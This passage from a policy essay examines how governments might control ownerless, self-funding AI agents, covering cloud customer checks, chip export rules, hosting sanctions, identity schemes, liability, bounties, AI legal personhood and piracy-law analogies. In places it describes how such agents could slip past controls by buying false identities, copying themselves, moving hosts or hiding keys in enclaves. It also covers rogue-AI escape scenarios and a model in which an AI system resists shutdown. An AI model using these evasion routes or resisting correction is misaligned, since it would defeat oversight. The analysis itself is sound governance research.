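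The proposal covers products that let customers run software they choose on rented equipment. This clearly includes the newsletter agent's server. It probably doesn't include the model the agent rents, because a customer who sends in articles and gets topics back cannot install anything. The agent might therefore fail the check for a server and still be able to buy inference.

The check applies only to foreign customers, which is a bigger gap. An ownerless agent has no nationality, and it could claim to be a small business in Ohio. The check would catch this lie only if cloud companies also demanded documents from customers who say they are American.

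The proposal does not seem to have become law. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as not yet enacted in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), though that entry relies on a copy from March 2025. The proposal rests on a national emergency over cyberattacks, which the president has since renewed, according to the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). A final rule would therefore still have a legal basis.

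*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies check who their customers are, keep records, verify what customers are doing and act against those who break the rules. Companies could do much of this without reading customers' data, because their own technical records show roughly how much computing a job used and whether it trained a large model or only ran one.

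Such records would help enforce a limit on large training runs. They would reveal much less about delegation, because a newsletter agent that needs a model for a few minutes a day looks like any other small customer. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in how software rents computing for itself, which might catch an agent when it rents a second server and copies itself there. But many lawful websites also rent extra servers automatically when they get busy, so a cloud company would need another reason for suspicion.

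### A rule that follows the chips

A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers American export controls, came into force on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier of advanced chips now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The data centre can be anywhere in the world. Data centres that already provide this much computing to such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

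BIS (2026) says the rule should prevent companies from getting round export restrictions by renting chips in third countries. It had previously advised that renting out computing power was a service not subject to export controls. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers, apparently because it thought its existing powers were insufficient. The rule may therefore be open to challenge in court.

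The rule also requires suppliers to ask about a data centre's customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who owns or controls its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the matter before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot safely avoid asking. An ownerless agent would have trouble answering questions about who owns or controls it.

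But the threshold is far too high to affect a single agent. BIS measures computing by multiplying a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold of 12 million equals roughly 760 H100s, which would cost about $45,600 a day to rent at $2.50 an hour each. The one-processor agent in the earlier example reaches about 0.1 per cent of the threshold, and DeepSeek-R1 on 16 processors reaches only 2 per cent.

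A government that wanted to reach ownerless agents could apply the same method with a lower threshold to customers from every country. Foreign data centres would have a strong reason to comply, because they need American chips. The drawback is that every small company renting a few processors would have to prove who owns it.

### Machines outside the large companies

Customer checks achieve little if agents can easily rent machines elsewhere. Amazon, Microsoft and Google received a little over 60 per cent of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group, a market research company. This share is only a rough guide to who controls capable hardware, because it includes spending on storage and ordinary servers and leaves out machines that companies keep for their own use.

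There is no reliable count of the processors available on decentralised compute networks. Suppose they offer the equivalent of 15,000 H100s. Epoch AI has estimated the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, so the networks would have less than 0.1 per cent of it. Yet they could still run 15,000 agents that each need one processor. They would also have nearly six times the 2,600 processors that outsiders would need to do a quarter of the million monthly writing jobs in the earlier example.

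Checks could therefore cover 99.9 per cent of the hardware and still leave enough unchecked to run many agents. But the agents would have to compete with one another and with lawful customers for the remaining processors, which would raise their costs. This would hardly affect the newsletter agent as long as it could buy inference from a company.

### Hosting companies that ignore complaints

Some hosting companies attract criminals by ignoring complaints and police requests, a business known as bulletproof hosting. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on Zservers, a Russian company that had rented servers to affiliates of the ransomware group LockBit. The United States sanctioned another Russian company, Aeza Group, in July, and all three governments sanctioned a third, Media Land, in November.

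Sanctions forbid people and companies in these countries to deal with the listed provider. The provider can then lose its payment services, its space in Western data centres and its connections to other networks. But investigators must identify a provider before it can be sanctioned, and sanctions do not apply to companies in countries that ignore them.

In November 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Hypercore, a British company, saying that Aeza had used it to move its internet addresses after the July sanctions. Customers whose provider moves this way may have to do little, because they can keep the same server under a new company name. Stark Industries, a hosting company that the European Union had sanctioned in May 2025, also moved its business to other companies. These cases resemble Garantex's move to Grinex and give little reason to think sanctions on one provider leave its customers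 without machines for long.

Sanctions may still raise prices. If moving to a bulletproof provider doubled the newsletter agent's costs to $60 a month, it would need 12 subscribers instead of six. It would also have trouble reaching them, because email services often reject messages from internet addresses with a bad reputation. Bulletproof hosting suits a fraud bot better, because it can earn enough to pay the higher price and may be able to send messages through stolen accounts.

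### Withdrawing a processor's certificate

Remote attestation relies on a key that the chip maker has certified, and the chip maker can withdraw that certificate. Intel, for example, issues certificates for individual processors and publishes lists of those it has withdrawn. Anyone who checks an agent's proof against these lists would reject it if it relied on a withdrawn certificate.

The chip maker mainly needs this power for processors with leaked keys or security flaws. If a court ordered it to use the power against an agent, the agent would keep running and could still spend its money. But subscribers and investors would lose their assurance that nobody had tampered with the agent. That would matter a great deal for an agent that manages other people's savings, but very little for one that publishes a newsletter.

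Withdrawing a processor's certificate could hinder an agent more when it tries to move or restart. Some systems store an agent's keys outside the enclave and release them only to a machine that passes attestation. An agent on such a system could not recover its keys on a machine without a valid certificate, so it would need another processor. An agent that already had copies on several machines would lose only one of them.

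The certificate belongs to the processor, so withdrawing it affects everyone who uses that processor's enclaves. If a hospital analyses patient records on the same machine, its software may also stop working until the hospital moves it to another machine. Withdrawing certificates from a whole line of processors would make it much harder for the agent to find a replacement, but would disrupt far more lawful users. The messaging service Signal, for instance, uses Intel enclaves to find out which of a user's contacts have accounts without seeing the user's address book. If a rented machine is known to run the agent, asking the owner to switch the machine off would be more effective and harm fewer people.

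### Identifiers for agents

Services could ask an agent whom it acts for, instead of identifying whoever rents a machine. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose shared systems for attributing an agent's actions to a person or company, similar to those that let a browser check which website it has reached.

Such an identifier could work in four steps:

1. An issuer, such as a bank, checks a person's passport and signs a digital certificate that links the person to the agent's public key.
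2. When the agent wants to buy something, the seller sends it a random number to sign.
3. The agent signs the number with its secret key and presents the certificate.
4. The seller checks both signatures and asks the issuer whether the certificate is still valid.

The seller does not need to learn the person's name, as long as the issuer knows it and would disclose it to a court. The issuer can also cancel the certificate, which would shut the agent out of every service that requires one. If the agent's owner died or gave up responsibility for it, the issuer could refuse to renew the certificate, and the agent would gradually lose its suppliers.

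Some companies already turn agents away. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that Amazon blocked Muse, a shopping agent from Meta, about two weeks after its launch in September 2026. Meta says users must approve every purchase, but Amazon cannot verify this. JPMorgan Chase has also barred outside agents from its customers' accounts. Proof, an identity company, offers a protocol called x401 that lets a website require an identity backed by a government document and a biometric check before approving a transaction.

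These refusals bind only the companies that choose them and work only if a company can recognise an agent. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself as an AI agent while browsing, but blocked it anyway, so Amazon must have had another way to recognise it. A widely used product from a large company is probably easier to recognise than a single agent that behaves like an ordinary customer.

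Sellers also have different interests. Amazon earns money from shoppers who browse its site and may not want another company's agent to come between them. A company that sells inference for cryptocurrency benefits from accepting an agent that pays on time. Identifiers would therefore spread slowly among the suppliers an ownerless agent needs most, unless required by law.

### Bought and borrowed identities

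Criminals already get around identity checks, as the SIM farm's customers and North Korea's remote workers did. An agent could do the same by buying stolen documents or paying someone to complete a biometric check. This is a serious objection to relying on identity checks, but they can be useful without stopping every false identity.

In the earlier example of a growing population, each copy started 0.20 new copies a week and takedowns removed 0.15. Suppose every new copy needs a new hosting account. If identity checks stop a share *b* of these attempts, the population shrinks when

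0.20 × (1 − *b*) < 0.15,

that is, when the checks stop more than a quarter of the attempts. A check that missed half of all false identities would reduce the spawn rate to 0.10, and the population would then shrink by about 5 per cent a week.

This result assumes that the agent loses something when an attempt fails. If it could try another hosting company a minute later with the same documents, the check would hardly slow it down. Hosting companies could increase that loss by telling one another about rejected documents or requiring a deposit. But sharing rejections would also spread mistakes, so a real customer wrongly rejected by one company could find it difficult to rent a server anywhere.

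Buying false identities would also add to an agent's costs. If one costs $60 and lasts six months before somebody discovers it, the newsletter agent pays another $10 a month and needs eight subscribers instead of six. If identities cost $600, it needs 26. A fraud bot that takes thousands of dollars from a single victim could easily pay either price. Identity checks would therefore tend to eliminate harmless agents with small profits before they eliminated the most dangerous ones.

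An agent could save money by using one identity for many copies of itself, but a hosting company that discovered the fraud could then close all the copies' accounts at once. Even a borrowed identity can help an investigator, because the person who lent it may know which wallet the money came from.

### Last-resort measures

All these controls depend on companies that can refuse to serve an agent. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice if these controls had failed. His paper for RAND, an American research organisation, concerns an AI system that has spread around the world, can survive without people and threatens humanity or the government's survival. An agent like the newsletter agent would not justify the measures he examines.

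The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. A single explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse strong enough to damage electronics over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. A metal building without windows can weaken the pulse tenfold, so the computers in a data centre might survive while the public's electricity supply failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and retaliate.

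#### Shutting down the internet

Vermeer examines three ways to shut down the internet:

- **Routing.** The largest network companies could stop announcing the routes by which data reaches their networks. Most of the internet would become unreachable, but the US government would have to control nearly all of these companies at once, and many are abroad.
- **Domain names.** Twelve organisations, nine of them American, operate the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. If all the root servers shut down, most look-ups would probably fail after about a day. A capable AI system could store the numerical addresses beforehand and carry on.
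- **Physical connections.** Governments could disconnect undersea cables and the buildings where networks exchange traffic. There are more than 600 active or planned cables and over 1,000 exchange points. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private connections would remain.

A shutdown would harm banking, public safety, traffic control and many other services that depend on the internet. Vermeer does not estimate how large this harm would be. He adds that a shutdown would only contain the AI system, and people would then have to find and remove it without the internet to coordinate their work.

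A self-supporting agent would be more vulnerable to a shutdown than the system Vermeer has in mind, because it could not collect payments or pay its rent. But its hosting company also could not collect rent from lawful customers, and might leave all the machines running until the connection returned. An agent with some money saved could then resume its business.

#### AI against AI

The third measure is to release other AI programs. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself to the machines the rogue system was using and use up their computing power. Another would hunt the rogue system and delete it. Vermeer thinks these programs might work better than the other options, partly because governments could give the hunters whole data centres to run on, while the rogue system would have to steal computing power. But both kinds are speculative. A hunter under strict human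 control might be too limited to defeat the rogue system, and one with more freedom might itself escape control. An off switch for the vermin would help people clean up afterwards, but the rogue system might find and use it first.

Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should prepare joint responses before a crisis. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, but notes that they would probably be better if the authorities knew where the system was running. The authorities would also need to know who was behind it. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and attribution emerged as a key requirement for an international response. An agent secretly controlled by a foreign government would call for a very different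 response from one that nobody controlled.

### Whether controls only make agents rarer

Qu and colleagues expect central control to make ownerless agents rarer but not eliminate them. They doubt that the law would deter every developer, since releasing an agent may take few resources and some people would do it out of curiosity, conviction or malice.

Their claim is convincing for ownerless agents in general but not for any particular agent or its copies. Once takedowns outpace new copies, every existing line dies out, and agents continue to exist only because people release new ones. Suppose people release *r* new agents a week, each copy starts *λ* new copies a week, and takedowns remove copies at a rate of *μ*. The population settles where arrivals equal losses, so its average size is

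*N* = *r* ÷ (*μ* − *λ*).

With two releases a week, a spawn rate of 0.10 and a takedown rate of 0.15, there would be about 40 agents. If stricter customer checks halved the spawn rate again, there would be 20. If no agent could copy itself, there would still be about 13. Without customer checks, the spawn rate of 0.20 would exceed the takedown rate, and the population would grow until it ran out of customers or machines.

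No publisher would abandon an agreement because of 40 newsletters, but 40 agents working at the pace of the one in Anthropic's extortion case could attack about 680 organisations a month.

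## Assigning an owner or a legal identity

Controls on money and computing can stop an agent, but they do not compensate its victims or provide anyone a government can hold to an agreement. A court could look for the person who launched the agent, or seize the agent's property without a defendant. Lawmakers could also assign the agent a new owner or make the agent a legal person.

### Liability for launching an agent

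In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, Bayern (2014) argues that the designer of a self-supporting program could be liable for negligence if the program was unreasonably dangerous. People who keep a physically dangerous system running could also be liable to its victims, though he thinks Bitcoin's programmers are too remote from any harm.

Negligence is hard to prove when an agent does something nobody could have foreseen. Fagan imagines a company whose software looks for gaps between existing patents and has a general instruction to generate profit. Without the company's knowledge, the software sets up a second business that sells medical diagnostic programs based on its discoveries. Fagan suggests that strict liability could make the company responsible for any harm, even without proof of carelessness.

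The company would also own the second business under the doctrine of accession, which gives a new thing to the owner of whatever it is closely connected to, as a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. Fagan defends this result by arguing that a company would invest less in developing its software if it could not keep the earnings.

None of this helps if nobody can trace the agent to a company. Making those who profit from an agent liable could reach a hidden owner, but a truly released agent has no owner to pay. Qu and colleagues would also keep liability for anyone who materially enables an agent's deployment, especially if required safeguards are missing. A hosting company that skipped an identity check might then have to pay when nobody can find whoever launched the agent. Victims could sue a company with money, but hosting companies would probably raise their prices or turn away small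 customers.

### Proceeding against the property

Maritime courts have long dealt with owners who are abroad or hard to identify. If a ship damages a pier, the court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay for the repairs, unless somebody provides security for the claim. American prosecutors can similarly bring a civil forfeiture case against property linked to a crime without charging anyone. In August 2020 they sought forfeiture of 280 cryptocurrency accounts they linked to North Korean hackers.

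Bayern sees no reason to stop people from suing a program itself, provided a court could enforce the judgment. He suggests enforcing it by getting into the system the program runs on and seizing the program's secret keys. Qu and colleagues also want the authorities to be able to freeze or seize an agent's funds.

A forfeiture case also puts pressure on a hidden owner, who can recover the money only by coming forward and showing a legal interest in it.

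But an agent's property is often harder to seize than a ship, and worth much less. The agent may hold ether under a key that exists only in an enclave, where no court can reach it. If the newsletter agent published an invented story that ruined a restaurant, the restaurant's owner might recover only the $30 in the agent's wallet. Seizure would work better against a fraud bot that keeps its victims' money in a stablecoin, because the issuer can carry out a court's order. The Tornado Cash ruling would probably not protect such coins.

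### Giving the agent to its captor

Fagan would give the agent a new owner, who would have a reason to look after it and be responsible for its taxes and accidents. Once nobody can trace an agent, he sees little point in reserving it for its creator. A creator who lost it by accident had not expected to, so that risk did not discourage him from building it. One who deliberately hid the connection may have been avoiding tax or liability. Fagan therefore favors first possession, the rule by which a hunter owns the wild animal he catches, because it quickly produces a responsible owner.

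His rule depends on where the agent runs. He would usually assign an agent on a private server to whoever has exclusive use of that server, much as a landowner can own animals that settle on enclosed land. Suppose an employee builds an AI program at a start-up and leaves, and the program later creates an agent that nobody can trace. If outsiders had no access to the server, the agent very likely came from inside the firm.

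If the agent is running on a cloud company's servers, Fagan would give it to the first person to gain decrypted access to it, rather than to the company. A company such as Amazon did nothing to attract the agent beyond offering its usual services, and has no more reason than anyone else to improve it. Decrypted access is easy to verify, and a new owner who has no use for the agent can sell it.

Breaking into a cloud account is generally illegal, so lawmakers would have to create an exception for hunters. That would endanger lawful customers, because a hunter may be unable to tell an ownerless agent from a company's confidential program until he has broken in. A court could give public notice and declare the agent ownerless before a hunter breaks in, but the notice would also alert the agent, which could then move. If the agent's key exists only in an enclave, capture may be impossible at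 any price.

Fagan acknowledges that several hunters may pursue the same agent and that all but one will waste their effort. He considers the race worthwhile if the benefits of bringing the agent under control outweigh the wasted effort.

#### Bounties

Fagan proposes that governments or charities subsidise capture when it costs more than the agent is worth. He opposes declaring the government the owner, because it would still have to capture the agent and would have less reason to hurry without competitors. The government could instead compete to capture the agent, and if it won, nobody would collect the bounty.

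Fagan would give control of a harmful agent to the owner of the private server it runs on, who can turn the machine off or remove its drives. A cloud company would have this responsibility only if it could easily isolate or delete the agent. If the agent hides among ordinary programs, a bounty would go to whoever first captures or eliminates it.

Bounties could also encourage people to release agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent is worth $1,000 to a buyer and costs $5,000 to capture, so attracting a hunter takes a bounty of at least $4,000. Someone who built a similar agent for $500 and kept its key could "capture" it at no cost and claim the same bounty. The authorities could make this fraud harder by checking where the agent's first coins came from and paying only for agents that had harmed people unconnected with the hunter.

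Capturing an ownerless agent would bring it under a limit on delegation, because the limit would bind its new owner. But a strict limit would also forbid the owner to run the agent. The owner would then gain only the money in its wallet and perhaps a list of subscribers, so bounties would have to cover nearly the whole cost of capture. First possession therefore works best where AI agents may lawfully do the work and worst under strict limits, which are the kind of agreement that ownerless agents threaten most.

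*Agent Inheritance Protocol* makes a similar comparison with wildlife law, whose treatment of feral animals varies by species. American law protects mustangs as part of the national heritage, while the authorities eradicate feral pigs as pests. The paper predicts that some ownerless agents will find defenders too. For example, readers might well object if a bounty hunter shut down an agent-run newsletter they liked.

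### A legal person with a bond

Qu and colleagues consider making an agent a legal person for limited purposes, as the law already does with companies. The agent would not receive human rights, but victims could sue it, and courts could fine it or order it to stop. It would have to carry insurance or post a bond, which is money set aside to pay claims.

Qu and colleagues warn that full personhood could shield an agent's makers from liability. Suppose a developer registers an agent with a $10,000 bond, and the agent causes $100,000 of damage. If only the agent is liable and it has no other money, its victims lose $90,000 and the developer can register another agent. They would therefore also hold liable the people who enabled or profited from the agent. If nobody can find those people, the victims can still collect the bond.

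A bond would be expensive for an agent with small profits. If borrowing $10,000 costs 5 per cent a year, the newsletter agent pays about $42 more a month and needs 15 subscribers instead of six.

Fagan objects that personhood would not make agents traceable. A registered agent could secretly create others, let them do the risky work and collect their earnings, just as a hidden human owner would. He prefers to give each agent a traceable owner.

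#### Companies without members

Software may already be able to acquire legal capacity through an American limited liability company (LLC), a flexible kind of business whose owners are called members. The idea of an ownerless company is older than AI agents. Bayern credits the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen with suggesting in 1986 that a corporation could become ownerless by buying back all its own shares. An LLC offers a simpler route, which Fagan describes in three steps:

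1. A person forms an LLC.
2. She adopts an operating agreement that requires the LLC to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. She withdraws, leaving the LLC without members.

A model law that several states have adopted dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern points out that the law does not list this rule among those an operating agreement cannot change, so the founder could apparently waive it and let the LLC continue indefinitely without members. The LLC could own property, open a bank account, sign contracts and hire a lawyer. One state that allowed this would be enough, because American courts apply the law of an LLC's home state to its internal affairs.

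Bayern thinks states could ask for something in return, such as an annual fee, an electronic address for lawsuits and the payment of any judgments. He notes that an LLC does not protect a designer from liability for her own wrongs, so a selfish developer has little reason to set one up. He suggests that future laws might encourage developers to do so by shielding them from direct liability for what the software does. Qu and colleagues warn about this kind of shield.

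In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the law professor Lynn LoPucki accepted that software could control a company, but saw this as a serious danger. LoPucki expected such companies to prosper first in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. Controlling a company would also give software an identity to hide behind. LoPucki doubted that any single government could prevent this, because companies can easily move their registration and governments compete to attract them.

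It is uncertain whether courts would accept a company without members. Bayern himself admits that the gap in the model law may be an oversight, and a judge could take the 90-day rule as a sign that lawmakers meant such companies to be temporary. Fagan finds an LLC more promising than a corporation, which must have human directors in Delaware and other states. He notes that New York allows an LLC 180 days without members, or another period set in its operating agreement. But he thinks the law probably prohibits companies without human managers.

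### Rights that give an agent something to lose

An agent that expects the authorities to shut it down has no reason to register. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that legal rights could change this. Their argument concerns future AI systems that are at least as capable as people and have goals that people do not share. Under present law, a company owns its AI system and will want to switch it off or reprogram it if the system has the wrong goals. The system then has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to act before it can. Legal penalties would do little to deter the system, because it already expects to be switched off.

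Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Both therefore attack, although both would be better off at peace.

A right not to be switched off arbitrarily may not solve the problem, because it helps the AI system only by making people worse off. Suppose people gain 3,999 from a one-sided attack instead of 5,000. They would have to give up at least 1,000 of this to make the AI system prefer obedience to fighting back. They would then have 2,999, less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AI system alone. The AI system would also doubt that people would keep a promise so much against their interests.

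Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which companies already have. In their example of a sale, the buyer pays 3 for goods worth 6 to the buyer and 1 to the seller, so both gain.

| What happens | Without an enforceable contract | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Both perform | Buyer 3, seller 3 | Buyer 3, seller 3 |
| Only the seller performs | Buyer 5, seller 0 | Buyer 2, seller 2 |
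| Only the buyer performs | Buyer 0, seller 5 | Buyer 2, seller 2 |
| Neither performs | Buyer 1, seller 1 | Buyer 1, seller 1 |

Without a contract, each side gains by cheating, so no sale takes place. A contract lets a court make the cheat pay damages and legal costs, so each side does best by keeping its promises. A contract could not directly prevent a catastrophic attack, because nobody would be left to sue. Salib and Goldstein argue that billions of small trades would instead deter an attack by making future cooperation worth more than anything either side could seize now. They acknowledge that conflict could still break out for other reasons.

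### Whether an agent would accept a limit

The newsletter agent is an easier case than the systems Salib and Goldstein have in mind, because it cannot threaten a state. A court could enforce a promise against it by taking its bond. But a limit on delegation restricts the trade that is supposed to make cooperation worthwhile. A government would therefore have to leave the agent some lawful work, for instance by licensing it to serve a limited number of subscribers.

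In an invented example, a licence allows an agent to serve 20 subscribers at $5 a month each. After paying $72 a month for computing and its bond, the agent has $28 left. Without a licence, it could serve 24 subscribers and pay no bond, leaving it with $90 a month, but the authorities would try to close it. An agent's average total surplus before closure is its monthly surplus divided by the monthly chance of closure.

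| Agent | Monthly surplus | Monthly chance of closure | Average total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed newsletter | $28 | 2% | $1,400 |
| Unlicensed newsletter, strong enforcement | $90 | 12% | $750 |
| Unlicensed newsletter, weak enforcement | $90 | 5% | $1,800 |
| Fraud bot | $10,000 | 50% | $20,000 |

The newsletter agent should accept the licence if the chance of closure without one is more than about 6 per cent a month. Rights can therefore make enforcement more effective, but they cannot replace it. The fraud bot should refuse, because even if police closed every fraud bot after a month, that month's proceeds would be about seven times the licensed newsletter's average total. If a gang controls the bot, the bot's rights are irrelevant because the gang takes the money and makes the decision.

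The calculation assumes that the agent pursues income over the long term. Salib and Goldstein require an AI system to respond to incentives, but not to be conscious. A program that only compiles and sends out articles would not apply for a licence, however generous the terms.

An agent that did respond to incentives might still distrust the offer. To register, it would have to reveal its wallet and perhaps its server, and a later government could cancel the licence and shut the agent down. Salib and Goldstein raise the same problem about a right not to be switched off. They answer that both sides gain from trade, but this argument is weaker here because a government that wants to limit delegation may see little benefit in an agent that publishes another automated newsletter.

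A further difficulty is that registration would bind only the registered copy of an agent. That copy could meet the three requirements for a workable promise: it could accept terms in its own name, open its accounts to inspectors and lose its bond if it cheated. But another copy on a different server could serve additional readers without a licence, and the copies as a group might lose little by forfeiting the bond. Inspectors could use remote attestation to check that the registered program cannot copy itself, but this would not show whether someone had copied it earlier.

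*Agent Inheritance Protocol*, which presents a fictional standard, concedes that the standard's ownership rule binds only those willing to follow it, but points out that law in general has the same weakness and is still useful. The first agents to be registered would probably be harmless ones, such as those that run newsletters. If hosting companies and model suppliers then had to refuse unregistered agents, investigators could concentrate on those that were still unregistered.

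## Making states police actors that sign nothing

A licence, a bounty or a court order has little effect if the agent's server is in a country that will not enforce it. If that country's government never signed the agreement, it has no duty to help. Faced with similar problems, governments have let any state act against pirates, ordered every state to act against terrorists seeking weapons, and put pressure on states that did too little about money laundering.

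### Pirates and the states that may seize them

On the high seas, a ship normally answers only to the state whose flag it flies, and other states need that state's consent to board it. Piracy is the old exception. Article 101 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which a British statute reprints under the heading *Definition of piracy*, has four main elements:

- Somebody commits an illegal act of violence, detention or depredation (plunder).
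- The purpose is private.
- The culprits are the crew or passengers of a private ship or aircraft.
- The target is another ship or aircraft on the high seas, or people or property on board. It can also be a ship, person or property in a place outside every state's jurisdiction.

The definition extends to anyone who knowingly takes part in running a pirate ship, and to anyone who incites or intentionally assists piracy.

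Any state may seize a pirate ship on the high seas, arrest the people on board and take the property, as the United Nations' *Legal Framework for the Repression of Piracy Under UNCLOS* explains. Lawyers call this universal jurisdiction, meaning authority over a crime that has no connection with the state's territory, ships or citizens.

Roach (2010), in *Countering Piracy off Somalia*, explains that the authority does not apply in a state's territorial sea, usually the first 12 nautical miles from the coast. Somali pirates could therefore escape into Somali waters until June 2008, when UN Security Council Resolution 1816 let foreign navies follow them. The navies needed permission from Somalia's transitional government, and Indonesia insisted that the arrangement must not become a general rule. In December the Council also authorised operations on land in Somalia.

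#### How rarely states prosecuted

States rarely used their right to prosecute pirates. *An Empirical Examination of Universal Jurisdiction for Piracy* (Kontorovich and Art, 2010) identified 1,158 attacks between 1998 and 2009 that any state could have prosecuted. Only 17, or about 1.5 per cent, led to a prosecution under universal jurisdiction. The rate rose from 0.5 per cent before 2008 to 3.2 per cent in 2008 and 2009, when Somali piracy had become an international crisis.

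These figures probably overstate the risk to pirates, because shipping companies do not report every attack. The figures also leave out prosecutions by states with an ordinary claim, such as the ship's flag state, but those seem to have been uncommon too. Investigations by local authorities appear in the records of fewer than 150 of the 1,158 cases.

Kontorovich and Art argue that the rate is low largely because a state that sends warships, holds a trial and runs a prison bears the whole cost, while every shipping nation shares the benefit. Around twenty countries sent ships to patrol off Somalia, but Kenya conducted 13 of the 17 prosecutions. In 2010 Kenya said it would accept no more suspects, though it later softened this position. Navies often let pirates go after destroying their weapons. According to a newspaper report that Kontorovich and Art cite, the Royal Navy captured 66 suspects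 in 2009 and freed them all.

States were more willing to act when they had something at stake. Kontorovich (2019), in *The Parochial Uses of Universal Jurisdiction*, found a direct national interest in almost all the Somali cases that relied on universal jurisdiction. Many shipowners register their vessels abroad, so universal jurisdiction let a country prosecute attacks on foreign-flagged ships that its citizens owned. Garrod, in *The Emergence of “Universal Jurisdiction” in Response to Somali Piracy*, examines ten years of state practice and criticises the common view of piracy as the model for universal jurisdiction.

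If states treated AI agents the same way, they would pursue those that robbed their own citizens or companies. Few would spend money pursuing an agent that sold unlicensed newsletters in another country's market.

#### Why Somali piracy fell and partly returned

| Period | Recorded attacks |
|---|---|
| 2006 | 18 |
| 2007 | 33 |
| 2008 | 117 |
| 2009 | 204 |
| 2011 | 237 |
| 2012 | 75 |
| 2013 | 15 |
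| January to September 2016 | 0 |
| 2024 | 8 |
| 2025 | 5 |
| January to July 2026 | 13 |

The figures up to 2009 are Kontorovich and Art's count of attacks off East Africa outside territorial waters. Later figures come from the International Maritime Bureau (IMB), which also counts attacks closer to shore, so the two sets are not strictly comparable. Digital Journal reported that there were no attacks in 2016, and MarineLink's *Somali Piracy Activity Hits 10-Year High* (2026) gives the figures since 2024.

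The IMB's director credited the fall mainly to foreign navies and better security on board, according to Shephard Media's *IMB warns of complacency over piracy*. Ships put up barbed wire, hired armed guards and followed a common set of precautions. Naval patrols and these precautions spread during the same years, so the totals cannot show which mattered more. Prosecution is a less likely explanation, because attacks kept rising until 2011 although trials had become more common. However, Kontorovich and Art's data end too early to show whether later trials helped.

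Another explanation concerns conditions on land. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) describes Somali piracy as a ransom business that relies heavily on facilities ashore. Pirates need somewhere to keep a captured ship while they negotiate, and a local authority can deny them that base in a way a distant navy cannot.

Events in 2026 give both explanations some support. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), the IMB's parent organisation, wrote in *Global maritime piracy and armed robbery increased in 2025* (2026) that naval presence had contained the Somali threat. Pirates then hijacked eight ships in the first nine months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Int'l maritime body urges vigilance amid resurgence of Somalia piracy* (2026), though activity remained far below its earlier peak. The ICC urged navies to stay visible in *Maritime piracy incidents fall to lowest since 1992, but risk remains*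 (2026). But PortNews' *Global piracy drops to lowest level since 1992 with 51 incidents* reports that forces from Puntland, a region of Somalia, captured 16 suspects in the case of the tanker Honour 25, in which five crew members died.

The return of piracy also suggests that the earlier measures had made it unprofitable without removing the people and places it needed. Controls on hosting and payments might likewise keep ownerless agents rare for years, which might tempt governments to stop funding those controls.

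#### Who the pirate would be

An ownerless fraud bot that robs people in many countries is about the most pirate-like agent imaginable, and it still fits the definition badly.

| Legal requirement | Somali pirates | Ownerless fraud bot |
|---|---|---|
| Violence, detention or plunder | They hijack a ship | Theft might count as plunder |
| Private ends | They want a ransom | Software may have no purpose that a court would recognise |
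| Crew or passengers of a private ship | They sail a skiff | It has no ship and no crew |
| High seas, or a place outside every state | They attack far from shore | Its server stands in some state's territory |
| People in control of the ship | The gang | Nobody can find any |

The last requirement comes from Article 103, which defines a pirate ship as one that "persons in dominant control" intend to use for piracy. A hidden owner would at least be such a person. The newsletter agent would not meet the first requirement, because publishing articles is neither violence nor plunder.

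Governments could write a wider definition, but that would take a new treaty or a change to the existing one. The Institut de Droit International (2023), an association of international lawyers, notes that even a modest extension of piracy law would require amending the convention.

Location is a deeper problem than wording. No state governs the high seas, so a warship can board a pirate vessel there without entering another country's territory. A server, like a ship in harbour, is inside a state's territory, so foreign police who break into it are acting inside that state.

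Resolution 1816 is a closer precedent, because it let outsiders operate where a government could not do the policing itself. But Somalia's government was exceptionally weak and welcomed the help. When American officials suggested sending forces against pirates in the Strait of Malacca, Indonesia and Malaysia refused because they feared for their sovereignty. A country with a large data-centre industry would probably react the same way.

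#### The Arrest Warrant case

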